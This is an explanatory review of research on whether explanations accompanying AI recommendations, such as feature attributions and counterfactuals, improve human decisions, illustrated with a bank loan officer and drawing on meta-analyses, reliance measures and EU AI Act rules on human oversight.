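# Do explanations of AI recommendations improve human decisions? The evidence, and the difficulty of explaining models with many factors and graded outputs

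## What an explanation of a recommendation is, and why it is expected to help

Many AI systems take in facts about a case and return a recommendation, which may be an answer, a score or a ranking. A person then makes the decision and is responsible for the result. Many of the models that make good recommendations are opaque, meaning that even the people who built them cannot tell from their internals why they gave a particular one. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to supply these reasons. An explanation is information that accompanies a recommendation to show why the system gave it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to the rule-based systems of early AI and dates its rise as an organised field to a 2016 programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human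 task performance* (Haag, 2026) notes that designers frequently assume explanations are beneficial. They usually expect explanations to help people decide better, and in particular to help them notice when the system is wrong.

A loan officer at a bank is reviewing an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, carries some debt and has lived at the same address for ten years. The bank's model processes these factors (inputs such as income or age, which the technical literature calls features) and returns one word, "reject". The officer can follow the recommendation or overrule it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses a bank like this to present an IBM toolkit of explanation methods, and its loan officer wants to check whether the recommendation is justified. With only the word "reject", she has to rely on her own reading of the file. Four kinds of explanation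 could add to what the file tells her.

A feature attribution gives each factor a signed number for its contribution to the output. The officer might see −0.30 for income, −0.25 for debt and +0.10 for length of residence, probably drawn as bars to the left and right of a line. Income and debt counted towards rejection, and length of residence counted a little against it. Haag treats this as the answer to a user who asks "why?" or "why not?". Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, produce explanations of this form.

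A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest possible, that would have changed the output if everything else had stayed the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant refused a loan at an income of £30,000 would have received it at £45,000. Usually several changes would have worked (more income, less debt, some of each), and the smallest is not always the most useful, since it may involve something the applicant cannot change, such as age. Wachter and colleagues therefore favour offering several explanations. They wrote with the applicant in mind, but the loan officer also learns how far the applicant fell short, and can treat a shortfall of £500 differently from one of £15,000.

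The officer could also look at other customers. ProtoDash, a method in the IBM toolkit, selects past applicants who resemble the current one and gives each a weight. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes the toolkit's web demonstration, in which a loan officer sees customers similar to an applicant named Robert, with the values they share with him highlighted, and learns how each of them repaid. This is a different kind of help, because if four out of five similar customers defaulted, the officer has evidence about Robert regardless of how the model assessed him.

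Finally, the explanation could be a written rationale, such as "Debt is too high for this income." Arya and colleagues describe one method for producing such sentences, called TED. If past officers wrote down their reasons and the bank kept them, the bank can train a model on the decisions and reasons together. For each new applicant, the model then returns a recommendation and a reason in the officers' own language. The reason is easy to read, but it is itself a prediction, roughly of what an officer would have written about a similar case. Language models now produce rationales for almost any answer without needing an archive of officers' notes.

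All four could accompany the same "reject" from the same model. Which one is best depends on who is asking and why. Arya and colleagues give the officer similar cases and the rejected applicant an explanation in terms of his own profile. Both are local explanations, which explain a single output. The bank's executives care little about any one applicant, so they get a global explanation, which covers the behaviour of the whole model.

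### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation. Suppose the bank used the rule "reject if debt exceeds 40 per cent of income and the applicant missed a payment last year". The officer can apply the rule to the file herself, repeating exactly what the computer did. Arya and colleagues call such a model directly interpretable and give a small decision tree as their example. Haag adds linear models, which multiply each factor by a fixed weight and add up the results. An opaque model needs a post-hoc explanation, produced by applying a separate procedure to the finished model. The procedure may vary the inputs and record how the output changes, or it may fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one.

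An officer who sees only a rule on a screen cannot tell whether it is a readable model or a surrogate for an opaque one. The IBM toolkit contains a program that learns short logical rules from data. If the bank trains it on repayment records, the resulting rule is the model. If the bank trains it on the outputs of an opaque model, which Arya and colleagues suggest as an option for the executives, the rule approximates that model and may disagree with it on any given applicant.

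Readability also depends on the reader. Afroogh and colleagues define opacity relative to a person, so a model may be transparent to its developers but opaque to a scientist in the relevant field or an ordinary user. Nearly anyone can read a linear model with three factors, but few people could follow one with three hundred in practice, even though it is readable in principle.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

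Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Readers can easily mistake plausibility for faithfulness, because they tend to assume that a convincing reason is the one the model used.

Suppose the model rejected the applicant mainly because of his postcode, but the explanation shown to the officer is "debt is too high for this income". This is plausible, since he does have debts and a careful lender might well refuse him for them, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't give the model's main reason. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Wachter and colleagues note in a footnote that a counterfactual describes what a belief depends on, even if the belief is false. Someone might, for example, trust a person more for being a Capricorn. A credit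 model trained on patchy data could learn a similarly baseless pattern, and "with a birthday in January, this applicant would have been accepted" would then be a faithful explanation. The officer would find it absurd and might conclude that the explanation software had broken. Unlike the debt explanation, though, it would help her, because it exposes a recommendation she ought to ignore.

The officer can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but judging its faithfulness requires going back to the model. This is fairly simple for a counterfactual, because someone can enter £45,000 in place of £30,000 and see whether the output changes, but there is no such direct test for a written rationale.

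Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful. They reason that if the explanatory model matched the original in its variables and mechanisms, the original would no longer be opaque and would need no explanation. They conclude that every post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This objection has some force against surrogates that stand in for a whole model, but it looks too strong as a general claim. A counterfactual can be exactly true of the model while leaving out nearly everything else about it. Such an explanation is incomplete rather than unfaithful, and Afroogh and colleagues themselves define completeness and faithfulness as separate properties.

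### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting explanations to improve decisions can be put as four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful.
2. The person understands it.
3. What the person understands helps to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.
4. The person acts on the difference.

When all of them hold, a feature attribution might accurately show the officer that the model's rejection rests mainly on an income of £30,000. She reads the chart correctly and knows from the interview that the applicant started a job at £48,000 last month, so she recognises that the figure is outdated and overrules the recommendation. She doesn't need to understand machine learning to do this, but she does need to know something about the applicant that was missing from the model's data, and the explanation needs to draw her attention to the income figure.

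If the explanation is unfaithful, the officer checks the wrong thing. When it cites an applicant's debt but the rejection was based on his postcode, she looks up the debt, finds that it is high, and becomes more confident in the rejection. The error is harder to spot because she checked conscientiously.

An accurate explanation doesn't help an officer who misunderstands it. A value of −0.30 may be in log-odds, a rescaled form of probability, but she could easily read it as a drop of thirty percentage points. Haag draws here on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task, and may perform worse when they first have to translate it. A tidy bar chart can look clear and make people confident even when they have misread it.

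The premise about telling right from wrong recommendations is probably the most demanding, and better explanation methods alone do not satisfy it. As Afroogh and colleagues observe, an explanation in XAI generally concerns how the model works rather than how the world works. "Rejected because income is £30,000" may be faithful and clear, yet the same words may appear for an applicant who would have defaulted and for one who would have repaid. Unless the officer has independent knowledge to compare it with, she learns why the model gave its output but not whether the output is correct. She may still feel better about the system because its outputs come with reasons.

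She may also see the problem and still follow the recommendation. Perhaps the bank makes her justify each override in writing, or she has forty files to clear by five, or she assumes the model has accounted for something she missed. The explanation has then helped her see the problem but has not changed her decision.

An invented example shows how explanations can raise trust without improving decisions. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applicants. Without explanations, the officer follows 72 of the 80 right recommendations and overrules 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so she decides 80 cases correctly. With explanations, she finds the system more convincing. She follows 76 of the right recommendations but overrules only 4 of the wrong ones, and again decides 80 cases correctly. She would report greater trust if asked, and she follows the model in 92 cases instead of 84, but she has made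 four fewer needless overrides and missed four more errors. To improve her decisions, the explanations would have had to increase the number of right recommendations she follows by more than the number of wrong ones.

Part of the field has aimed directly at trust. Afroogh and colleagues report that the DARPA programme named trust as its central objective. A more careful aim is calibrated trust, which rises when the system is right and falls when it is wrong, but this depends on users being able to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

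An explanation could change decisions even if one of the four premises fails. The record of how similar customers repaid is useful to the officer even if it reveals nothing about the model's computation, and Haag cites a suggestion that explanations encourage people to give up a first hunch and consider alternatives. An explanation could also make decisions worse. Haag cites other work in which explanations changed how people weighed the information before them, and performance fell. Better decisions in a study are therefore not enough to show that the intended mechanism, which the four premises describe, produced them.

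### Other purposes, and what the law requires

Explanations have purposes besides improving the officer's decision. Wachter and colleagues list three aims on behalf of the applicant: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a different result next time. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations in *What goes into an explanation?* that reasons help people challenge a decision or change their behaviour, and that naming who is responsible for a system makes accountability traceable. Developers also use explanations for debugging, and even Afroogh and colleagues, who want the field to change course, accept that the tools are useful for this. An experiment in which loan officers decide no better with explanations does not refute these uses. Each needs its own test, such as whether applicants win more of the appeals they deserve to win, or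 whether developers find more faults. Faithfulness to the model still matters for most of these uses, because an applicant who is told that his debt decided the result, when the model relied on his postcode, will contest the wrong factor.

The EU's AI Act covers both the officer and the applicant. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools but does not require an explanation with every recommendation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation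 using the system, here the bank. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 86 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. How much it gives a rejected applicant today is uncertain, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk also do not apply until December 2027.

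## How to tell a better decision from greater trust

Trust is a person's stated belief that a system is competent and dependable, so researchers measure it by asking. The loan officer might rate "I can depend on this model" from 1 to 7. Reliance is how far her decisions follow the recommendations, and researchers measure it from those decisions. She could distrust the model and follow it anyway because the bank expects her to, or trust it because it keeps agreeing with her. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people follow an AI in the right cases.

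People's stated confidence can also rise when their decisions get worse. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) describe five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled.

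Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, usually measured as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Underreliance is rejecting a correct recommendation, measured as the share of correct recommendations that people reject. Explanations that are merely persuasive lower underreliance but raise overreliance, so a study that reports only one of these measures can be misleading.

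Human-AI synergy is a higher standard, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than whichever does better alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, measure it with Hedges' g, the difference between the team's average score and the better solo average, in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. This value can be negative even when the person benefits greatly from the AI. If a person scores 62 alone, the AI scores 80 alone and the two together score 78, the person has gained 16 points, but there is no synergy because the AI does better alone.

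### Deciding twice

Suppose the model wrongly recommends rejection and the officer rejects. This counts as overreliance, but she might have turned the applicant down without any advice. To check whether the recommendation changed the decision, researchers usually ask people to decide before seeing it and again afterward. Raees and Papangelis found this two-stage design in 20 of their 22 experiments. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used it with 306 people and a task much like the officer's. Participants read a loan application with eleven factors and judged whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's prediction, in most conditions with explanations, and could change their answer.

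The design gives three measures:

- **Switch fraction** = decisions changed after seeing the recommendation ÷ all decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, and define reliance as the probability that the person ends up with the AI's answer in those cases.
- **Relative AI reliance** = cases switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
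- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person kept a right answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Someone who adopts every recommendation scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance. We could not tell whether people were wise to switch from how often they switched alone.

This design may make people think harder than they would at work, because they have to commit to an answer first. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions of re-arrest and found no clear difference in accuracy between people who decided first and people who saw the recommendation straight away. But when Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, the best achievable score differed between the two groups, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears that deciding first makes no difference.

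### A hundred cases

A second invented example, which includes the officers' first answers, shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Two groups of officers each decide 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right in 80. One group has AI-only support, meaning the recommendation without an explanation, and the other also gets explanations. Before any advice, both groups are right in 50 of the 80 cases the AI gets right and in 12 of the 20 it gets wrong. No officer changes an answer that matches the AI's.

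| | AI-only support | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 64 | 74 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 74 | 78 |
| Switch fraction, of 42 disagreements | 16 (38%) | 32 (76%) |
| Relative AI reliance, of 30 | 14 (47%) | 24 (80%) |
| Relative self-reliance, of 12 | 10 (83%) | 4 (33%) |

With explanations, officers made four more correct decisions but caught only 4 of the model's errors, down from 10. The explanations made them follow the AI twice as often when they disagreed with it, which raised accuracy because the AI was usually right. The explanations therefore helped if the bank introduced them to improve decisions, but made things worse if it wanted officers to catch the model's mistakes.

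Explanations stop helping when the AI is less accurate. At the same rates of acceptance and rejection, an AI that is right in only 60 cases out of 100 gives 48 + 20 = 68 correct decisions without explanations and 55.5 + 8 = 63.5 with them. The two totals are equal when the AI is right in about 71 cases. The result also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With the stronger AI, explanations prevent ten needless rejections of right advice but let through six more errors, so they do net harm if a missed error is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a needless rejection.

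Synergy gives another ranking. The stronger AI would score 80 alone, so neither group reaches synergy, and both would have done better by accepting every recommendation. With the weaker AI, officers alone would score 61.5 at the same rates, so both groups show synergy, but explanations reduce the margin from 6.5 cases to 2.

A similar pattern has appeared in real data, although the experiment varied AI help, not explanations. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers, either alone or with an AI assistant. Overall accuracy was 62.5 per cent alone and 61.7 or 64.5 per cent with help, depending on the assistant. With help, people caught 20.6 per cent of the AI's errors, down from 36.7 per cent alone.

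Guo and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's, and they divide the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real people did. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. With perfect hindsight, the ideal decision-maker would score 92 in the 100 cases, because the officer and the AI make the same mistake in the other eight. Officers with AI-only support fall 18 short, 14 from following the AI too rarely and 4 from choosing badly when to follow it. Officers with explanations fall 14 short, 2 from reliance and 12 from discrimination. The 92 overstates what the ideal decision-maker could score with only the information on the screen, but the comparison still shows that these explanations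 left people worse at telling good advice from bad.

Guo and colleagues found a similar imbalance in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from a law school admission test. Explanations had brought no measurable improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Participants followed the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

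### What an ideal reasoner could gain

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to measure how much an explanation could help even in principle. A decision problem consists of possible states (the applicant will repay or default), actions (lend or refuse), a payoff for each combination of state and action, and signals that carry information about the state. An ideal reasoner knows how often every combination of signals and states occurs, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If R(V) is the payoff this reasoner can expect with signals V, and R(∅) is the payoff it can expect from the overall default rate alone, the value of the information in V is R(V) − R(∅).

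Let X be the applicant's file, Y the recommendation and Z the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that

R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y).

The explanation software computes Z from X and Y, so an ideal reasoner who has both can already work out Z. Learning Z therefore changes neither the reasoner's estimate of the probability of default nor the best action. By the same argument, the recommendation adds nothing when the file contains all the model's inputs, so a reasoner this ideal would not need the model.

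Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers explanations is assuming that people are irrational. The proof is sound, but "irrational" seems too strong. The officer who knew about the applicant's new job already had every fact she needed, and the explanation only drew her attention to the outdated income. Needing that reminder is a human limit of the kind Guo and colleagues have in mind. The proof also requires her to have all the model's inputs, so it would not apply if her screen left out the applicant's postcode and she learned it from the explanation.

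She may also not know what the model has learned. Methods such as LIME and SHAP probe the model with altered inputs, so their output gives information about how it behaves. A perfectly logical officer who was unsure whether the model relied on postcodes could learn from this and adjust how far she follows it. The ideal reasoner gains nothing because it already knows how the model behaves. So the argument establishes only that an explanation gives no new evidence about the applicant to someone who has the whole file and knows how the model's outputs relate to repayment.

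It also gives researchers a test to run before an experiment. They first estimate R(X) − R(∅), the most that anyone could gain from the information in the cases. They then collect decisions from people without explanations and work out how much useful information those decisions leave unused. If little is left unused, no explanation can improve the decisions much. Finally, they run the usual randomised comparison of people with and without explanations.

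Guo and colleagues applied this to two older experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that participants weren't already using, and they changed accuracy by between -2 and +1 percentage points. In the other, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Heatmaps highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. These results fit the theory reasonably well, though Guo and colleagues knew them beforehand.

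In another condition of the fake-review experiment, the heatmap highlighted words at random, and accuracy rose by 7 points. Random highlighting contains no information about the model's reasoning, so most of the benefit of the real heatmaps may have had little to do with their content. As in the 100-case example, accuracy probably rose because people accepted more predictions from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Lai and Tan found that people accepted the AI's predictions more often as they received more material with them (they called this trust, though it is reliance). The 2024 reanalysis found that participants would have scored higher by accepting every prediction. It also found that stating the AI's accuracy did more than heatmaps to help people choose when to follow it.

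The theory suggests that explanations should aim instead to point people towards information they have missed. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) introduces ILIV-SHAP, a variant of SHAP based on this principle. It shows how each factor affects the value of the information that the prediction could add to a human decision.

### Experiments without a findable right answer

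The same framework supports a criticism of the experiments. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a participant's decision flawed only if an ideal participant could have worked out the best decision from the information provided.

In their invented example, researchers ask people to decide whether to book each of 20 flights with the help of a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or pass up one that is on time. The screen shows the flight's details, the prediction and "the model's confidence". The researchers never tell participants how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence figure depends on which prediction the model made, so even an ideal participant could not calculate when to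 follow the model. Yet when people who also see explanations follow more wrong predictions, the researchers report that explanations promote overreliance.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published experiments on AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 39 had tasks with a right answer, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition.

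Hullman and colleagues argue that if participants draw on their own knowledge of flights or loans, researchers are scoring how well those prior beliefs happen to match the data in the experiment. This argument is persuasive where a study claims to have found a bias. In the 100-case example, officers who could not tell which 20 recommendations were wrong would do best to accept all 100. They would then follow every wrong recommendation without making an error of reasoning.

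The criticism applies less to the simpler finding that explanations changed accuracy. Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-designed randomised experiment can show such a change even when participants know too little to make the ideal decision, and that may be all a bank needs to choose between two screens. Still, a finding of no improvement is hard to generalise if participants had no way to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger and colleagues found across 74 studies that this is common. The typical experiment was a single session with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been correct, and the median number of cases was 30.

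### Shared evidence that looks like a second opinion

People may also misjudge how much a recommendation adds to what they know. Suppose the applicant's debts make default three times as likely as repayment, while the officer's interview with him favours repayment by four to one. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she can multiply the odds. The odds of default are then 3 to 4, which slightly favours lending. The model uses only the debt figure and gives odds of 3 to 1 for default. She has already counted that evidence, so her answer should stay the same. If she treats the model's output as new evidence, she multiplies by three again, gets odds of 9 to 4 for default, and wrongly rejects the applicant.

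Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT and Northwestern University, works out when it does harm. The paper represents the person's evidence and the AI's as log-odds, H and A, which can be added when the evidence is independent. A person who ignores the overlap between the two decides by the sign of H + bA, where b is the weight she gives the AI, and b = 1 means she takes its evidence at face value. Let s be the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. In the model, assistance makes her less accurate than she would be alone if s is greater than 1 − b/2 and the AI's capability is below (b + 2s − 2)/b times her own. For example, if b = 1 and s = 0.9, assistance makes her less accurate when the AI has less than 80 per cent of her capability.

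*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's announcement of 30 November, opens by saying that even the most capable AI assistant will not help someone who fails to notice that it is repeating what she knows. The mathematics supports a narrower claim, because the capability threshold never exceeds the person's own capability, so only an AI weaker than she is can do harm. Making the AI more capable can lower accuracy, but only as it improves from very weak to fairly weak. The losses are also modest. For someone who is right 76 per cent of the time alone, with b = 1 and 90 per cent overlap, accuracy falls to a low of about 75 per cent and then recovers. At b = 1, no degree of overlap lowers accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points, and larger losses require overtrust.

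Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing an AI's response. Assistance raised accuracy from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent. The estimated overlap was 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models, and the data ruled out the possibility that people ignored it completely. People gave the AI only about 0.285 of the ideal weight. At that weight, assistance would do harm only if the overlap exceeded 86 per cent, far above either estimate.

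The participants' main problem was trusting the AI too little, at least with GPT-4o, the stronger model. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4 per cent, while people using it scored 85.1 per cent. They followed it in 70 per cent of disagreements, and a simulated rule that followed it in about 92 per cent would have raised their score to 87.7 per cent. The same kind of rule lowered the score with Llama-3.1-8b by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues attribute this drop to information that the rule lacked, since the participants could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

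Kong and colleagues did not vary explanations, but their model suggests one way explanations could help. If a feature attribution showed the officer that the AI's "reject" was based on the same debt figure she had already weighed, she could give less weight to its agreement with her. She might equally take it as confirmation that she was right about the debt.

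## What explanations add on average across experiments

Some experiments find that people decide better with explanations, some find no difference, and a few find that people decide worse. Many of the experiments are small, so chance alone could account for part of the disagreement. Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments into one estimate, now provide evidence on whether explanations improve decisions.

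### How a meta-analysis pools experiments

Experiments use different tasks, so analysts convert the results to a common scale, usually Hedges' g, before averaging them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues asked people to judge from a photograph whether a meal's fat content exceeded a threshold. People who saw only the AI's recommendation were right 68 per cent of the time on average, and those who also saw explanations were right 74 per cent of the time. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11.8 points, so the difference was 6 ÷ 11.8 = 0.51 standard deviations. Correcting for small samples gives a Hedges' g of 0.50.

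By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average person with explanations does better than about 69 per cent of people without them.

The analyst then averages the effects, weighting each experiment by 1/(v + τ²), where v is the variance expected from sampling error in an experiment of that size and τ² is the variance of the true effects between experiments. Small experiments have a large v, so they count for less. In the comparison by Schemmer and colleagues, the largest effect, a g of 1.36, came from a diabetes task with only 15 people in the explained group. That experiment received 4 per cent of the total weight, compared with 16 per cent for an experiment with 312 people.

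Including τ² allows the effect of explanations to vary between settings. The pooled g estimates the average effect, and its 95 per cent confidence interval shows the precision of that estimate. A prediction interval, which can be far wider, shows the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. He included only experiments that gave different kinds of support to different people, showed the explanation during the task and scored decisions as right or wrong. The last requirement excludes most work on prices and rankings. He also left out experiments in which participants had to guess the model's output, since these test whether people understand the model, not whether they decide well.

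People who received a recommendation with an explanation did better than people who had no advice, by g = 0.52 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), and better than people who received a recommendation alone, by g = 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained advice would outscore 70 per cent of people with no advice, but only 54 per cent of people with unexplained advice. In the experiments Schemmer and colleagues pooled for the second comparison, individual accuracy typically varied by 5 to 12 percentage points, so a g of 0.09 would mean about one extra correct decision in 100, or less.

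Only the comparison with AI-only support measures what the explanation adds. The comparison with no support measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the explanation, and most of that effect appears to come from the recommendation. In the experiment on meals, people with no help were right 46.5 per cent of the time, and people given recommendations with explanations were right 74 per cent of the time. The recommendation alone accounts for 21.5 points of that 27.5-point difference, and adding the explanation accounts for the other 6.

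This mistake is easy to make because researchers commonly call the whole package of prediction and explanation "XAI-based support", so claims about its benefits sound like claims about explanations. In their abstract, Schemmer and colleagues report a positive effect of XAI on performance, then two sentences later report that explanations had no effect compared with predictions alone. Many experiments also lack a group that gets predictions without explanations. Schemmer and colleagues found 33 comparisons of explained advice with no advice but only 11 with AI-only support. In one of the experiments without such a group, Lai and colleagues found that people spotted fake hotel reviews 72 per cent of the time with a prediction and highlighted words, up from 60 per cent unaided. We cannot tell from that result whether the highlighting helped.

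The estimates have changed little as experiments have accumulated. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) contains an earlier, smaller version of the same analysis.

| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explained advice against no advice (g) | Explained advice against AI-only support (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
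| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The conclusion changed from "no effect" in 2022 to "a small effect" in 2026 because the interval narrowed until it no longer included zero, while the estimate itself hardly changed. The later analyses reuse many of the earlier experiments, so the three results are not independent. The analyses also differ on what counts as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues include a displayed confidence score, whereas Haag allows one in AI-only support.

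### How solid the small gain is

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials. The most common problem was that researchers did not explain how they assigned people to groups. Other studies dropped participants after assignment or had no published plan to check the analysis against. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger benefits from explanations, with g at 0.28 for high risk, 0.11 for some concerns and 0.05 for low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled estimate falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15).

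The estimates of 0.07 and 0.09 are practically the same, so it matters little that the interval now includes zero. The pattern across the three groups matters more. It suggests that the true average is probably somewhat below 0.09, and the 17 low-risk studies on their own are compatible with no benefit. Haag was also fairly lenient, rating a study as low-risk if its only fault was a missing analysis plan.

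He concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting. His own checks support this only in part. When he removed the five most extreme of the 68 estimates, g rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, but the share of variation not explained by sampling error fell from 50 to 15 per cent. Removing extreme results always makes the rest more alike, but a fall this large suggests that explanations made little difference in most of the settings tested and a large difference in a few. Schemmer and colleagues, with far fewer data, had calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74, which includes both substantial harm and substantial benefit.

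The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had a g of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), explanations by example 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactual explanations −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). The intervals overlap heavily, and differences this large could easily arise by chance, so the results don't show that feature attributions work and the others do not, even though only the interval for attributions excludes zero. In Haag's 2024 version the order was nearly the reverse, with examples at 0.18, counterfactuals at 0.17 and attributions at 0.06.

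These figures also don't show that all types of explanation are equally good. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. The counterfactual category is also mixed, because Haag includes "anchors" in it. An anchor is a rule stating which inputs are enough to fix the model's output, whatever the other inputs are, so the loan officer learns from it what would *not* change the decision.

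### Explanations and human-AI synergy

A stricter test is whether explanations help people with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone (human-AI synergy). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

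Explanations did not change this. The supplement by Vaccaro and colleagues gives a synergy of −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, a difference well within chance. The gain over people alone was also nearly the same, at 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. These results agree with Haag's but are weaker evidence of what explanations add, because they largely come from comparing different experiments, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiment.

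Synergy did depend on whether people or the AI performed better alone. It was positive (0.46) where people did and negative (−0.54) where the AI did. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI with 73 per cent accuracy on several tasks. People classifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its every prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

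Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to put less emphasis on explanations and more on factors such as this one. That advice seems premature, because an average difference near zero could mean that explanations never matter, or that they help under some conditions and hurt under others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features of an experiment, but note that they had too few studies to detect this.

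### The possible role of feedback

Berger and colleagues checked the same 74 papers for one such condition, outcome feedback, which means that participants learn the correct answer after deciding. Only ten papers included any experimental conditions with this feedback.

Synergy was clearly negative when people had explanations but no feedback, at g = −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), and 0.3 (−0.18 to 0.48) when they had both. These estimates are Bayesian, so each interval contains the value with 95 per cent probability. The difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94), and Berger and colleagues put the probability that it is positive at 97 per cent. They found no sign that feedback made a difference in conditions without explanations.

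The −0.31 compares people who had explained advice with the better of the person alone and the AI alone. People with unexplained advice usually fall short of that standard too, so the figure does not mean that explanations lowered performance by that amount.

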